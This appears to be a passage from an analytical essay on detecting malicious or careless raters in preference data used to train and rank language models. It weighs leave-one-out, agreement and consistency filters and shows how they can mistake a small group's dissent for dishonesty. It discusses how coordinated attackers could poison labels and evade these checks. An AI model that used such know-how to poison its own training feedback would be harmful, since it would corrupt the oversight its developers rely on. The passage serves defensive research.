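To find suspicious raters, the developer could remove each rater in turn, recalculate the result and see how much it changes. The table shows these changes for the running example, before and after an attacker takes over three of A's supporters in D.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| D's votes | 6 for A, 4 for B | 3 for A, 7 for B |
| A's overall share | 52.0% | 49.0% |
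| Change without one of A's supporters in D | −0.44 points | −0.78 points |
| Change without one of B's supporters in D | +0.67 points | +0.33 points |
| Change without one majority rater | About 0.05 points | About 0.05 points |

The check flags all ten members of D, honest or not, because their weights are large. After the attack, the three raters with the most influence are A's remaining honest supporters. If the developer removed them as outliers, every remaining member of D would choose B, and A's share would fall to 46%.

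Testing larger sets doesn't solve this. After the attack, removing any three of B's seven supporters in D would restore A's majority, but only one of the 35 possible sets of three consists of exactly the three attackers.

Huang and colleagues apply a faster version of the check to rankings of language models. It takes under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes. They asked GPT-5.1 to assess the two votes that determined the top position, and it rated both as atypical. But an unusual vote can be sincere, and Huang and colleagues do not claim that these were malicious. The heavily weighted panelist in the 2016 Daybreak poll would also have stood out, although there is no sign that he lied.

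Retraining a reward model without each label in turn would take too long, so *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each label affects the model's performance on a separate validation set. When the researchers flipped some labels to favour longer or more flattering responses, this method detected the flipped labels better than the alternatives they tested. But it needs a validation set built for the particular bias. If majority raters supplied that set, honest labels from D could look harmful simply because they disagree with it.

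### Filters that mistake dissent for dishonesty

Many screening methods measure how often a rater agrees with other people. OpenAI has used agreement with its own researchers as one of four criteria for selecting labelers, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025).

Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026), in *Brexit Means Brexit*, used such a filter on workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Eight workers read each Reddit post and decided whether it was for Brexit, against it or neither. When agreement fell unexpectedly in two batches, the researchers found that a few prolific workers were labelling without reading. They flagged anyone who agreed with the majority of the other workers less than 25% of the time and had others redo the work. Agreement rose from 75% to 87% in one batch and from 71% to 91% in the other. For later batches, they accepted only workers with at least 50% agreement.

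Using the filter here was reasonable because workers were asked what a post said, not what they thought of Brexit. But it could miss careless workers. Someone choosing among the three labels at random would agree with the majority about a third of the time, enough to pass the 25% rule. In the final dataset, 78% of posts were "neither", so a worker who always chose that label would have passed both rules. The researchers also dropped posts on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed. Pro-Brexit posts, the rarest kind, had the lowest agreement, so this step probably removed a larger share of them than of other posts.

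Preference labels ask for opinions, which makes the filter much more dangerous. Suppose D and the majority hold opposite views on 90 of 100 pairs about religion, and every honest rater follows their own group's view 80% of the time:

| Rater | Expected agreement with the overall majority |
|---|---|
| Honest majority rater | 80% |
| Impostor in D who answers like the majority | 80% |
| Rater who tosses a coin | 50% |
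| Honest member of D | 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26% |

A 25% rule would remove about a third of D's honest members by chance, and a 50% rule would remove nearly all of them, but neither would remove the impostors.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on two real datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers, people whose answers were not genuine. One dataset had 123 people rating the safety of chatbot conversations, 19 of them spammers. The other had 207 people answering survey questions about their work, 40 of them spammers. The filters again often removed people who disagreed with the others instead of spammers. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone.

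Most spammers' answers looked like those of honest raters. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, and a person who always gives the most common answer agrees with others quite often. The filters, however, worked best on simulated spammers who answered at random.

Fleisig and colleagues found that removing fewer than 5% of raters was safest, because removing more pushed the average answers away from those of the honest raters. They could find only two suitable datasets, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Even so, such a limit gives D little protection. In a pool of 1,000 raters, 5% is 50 people, so a filter could remove all 10 members of D without exceeding the limit.

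### Modelling group differences and spam together

Comparing raters with their own group should avoid much of the problem of mistaking a minority's disagreement for error. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does this with a statistical model that assumes each group has its own correct label for every item. It also assumes that a rater either gives their group's label or spams, and that a spammer's answer follows their own habits, such as always saying yes. From the labels alone, the model estimates each group's correct label for each item and how often each rater spams. An earlier model, MACE, is similar but assumes one correct label for everyone, so it treats a minority's disagreement as error.

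Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on 150 simulated raters, about a fifth of whom were in a minority. Each of 500 items received five labels. As the share of spam rose from 0% to 25%, accuracy in recovering the minority's opinion fell by an average of 4.22%. NUTMEG's estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE's.

With 10% spam, reaching 92% accuracy took five labels per item when the minority made up 30% of the raters, and more than 15 when it made up 10%. In both cases, roughly 1.5 labels per item came from the minority. If the same number were enough for D, which is 1% of the pool, each item would need around 150 labels. Sending every item to two or three members of D would take far fewer labels, and Ivey and colleagues likewise recommend making sure each group is covered instead of just collecting more labels.

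On real data, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgements of politeness better than those trained on raw labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. In these tests, the researchers left out groups that supplied 5% or less of the labels, a cutoff that would have excluded D.

The simulated spammers also answered at random and independently. Coordinated attackers are a different problem, because the model infers D's opinion from the labels of D's recorded members. If 15 impostors joined the ten real members and all gave the same answers, the model could infer that those answers were D's opinion and classify the real members as spammers. A sincere member of D who disagrees with the rest of the group also looks like a spammer, since the model allows only one correct label per group.

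### Comparing raters with themselves

A developer can screen raters without relying on a majority by checking whether they contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found many such contradictions in two preference datasets. One person in PRISM scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

In their main test of how such inconsistency affects results, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were. They compared the variation in each person's ratings within a topic, such as self-harm, with the variation across random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. The researchers report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6%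 of prompts.

That figure may overstate the effect of the filter. In their detailed simulation, which drew five raters at a time, using only consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts, and using only inconsistent raters changed it on 11. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the figure may combine the two comparisons. If it does, the filter alone changed the verdict on only 11% of prompts. It is also unclear whether the new verdicts were better. Prompts on one topic can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful rater may have good reason to vary their ratings.

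Demographics, politics and psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency. By contrast, *PluriHarms* found that traits such as education helped explain disagreements about harm. A consistency filter is therefore less likely than a majority filter to remove one group's members, although this evidence doesn't cover a group as small as D.

Repeating questions is a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, separated by at least 20 others. Suppose a member of D judges 20 pairs twice and the developer requires the same choice on at least 15. A rater who tosses a coin has a 2% chance of passing, while an honest rater who repeats 90% of their choices has a 99% chance. Swapping the order of the responses the second time also catches raters who always pick the first one. But for someone who labels 100 pairs, 20 repeats are a fifth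 of the work. The test also misses an attacker who chooses the same response both times.

### What ten raters can reveal

Suppose three of D's ten members vote for A and seven for B. Before seeing the votes, the developer thought there was a 5% chance that three attackers in D would vote for B. If the developer knows nothing about D's real opinion and considers every level of support for A equally likely, then:

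probability of three votes for A if everyone is honest = 1/11

probability of three votes for A if three attackers vote for B = 1/8

The second probability is only 1.375 times the first, so the votes raise the developer's estimate of the chance of an attack from 5% to about 7%. Even if the developer knew that 60% of D prefer A, the estimate would rise only to 19%. Ten votes on one pair are too few to distinguish an attack from an ordinary difference of opinion.

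With 100 pairs, crude attacks can be detected. Suppose D splits 60–40 on every pair and honest members answer independently. Three honest members would all choose the same response on about 28 pairs, so three who do so on all 100 have almost certainly copied one another or used the same source.

A targeted attack is much harder to detect. Three honest members would all choose the less popular response on about 6 of the 100 pairs (0.4³ = 6.4%). Three attackers who answer honestly on 95 pairs and all choose the less popular response on the other five would agree on it on about 11 pairs in total. But ten people form 120 groups of three, and on average six or seven of those groups would reach 11 by chance even if everyone were honest. The developer would also have to infer which response is less popular in D from the same ten people.

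To detect such an attack, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using questions with known answers and recording how long raters spend on a task. Trap questions and identity checks can also help, but a patient attacker who belongs to D may pass them all.
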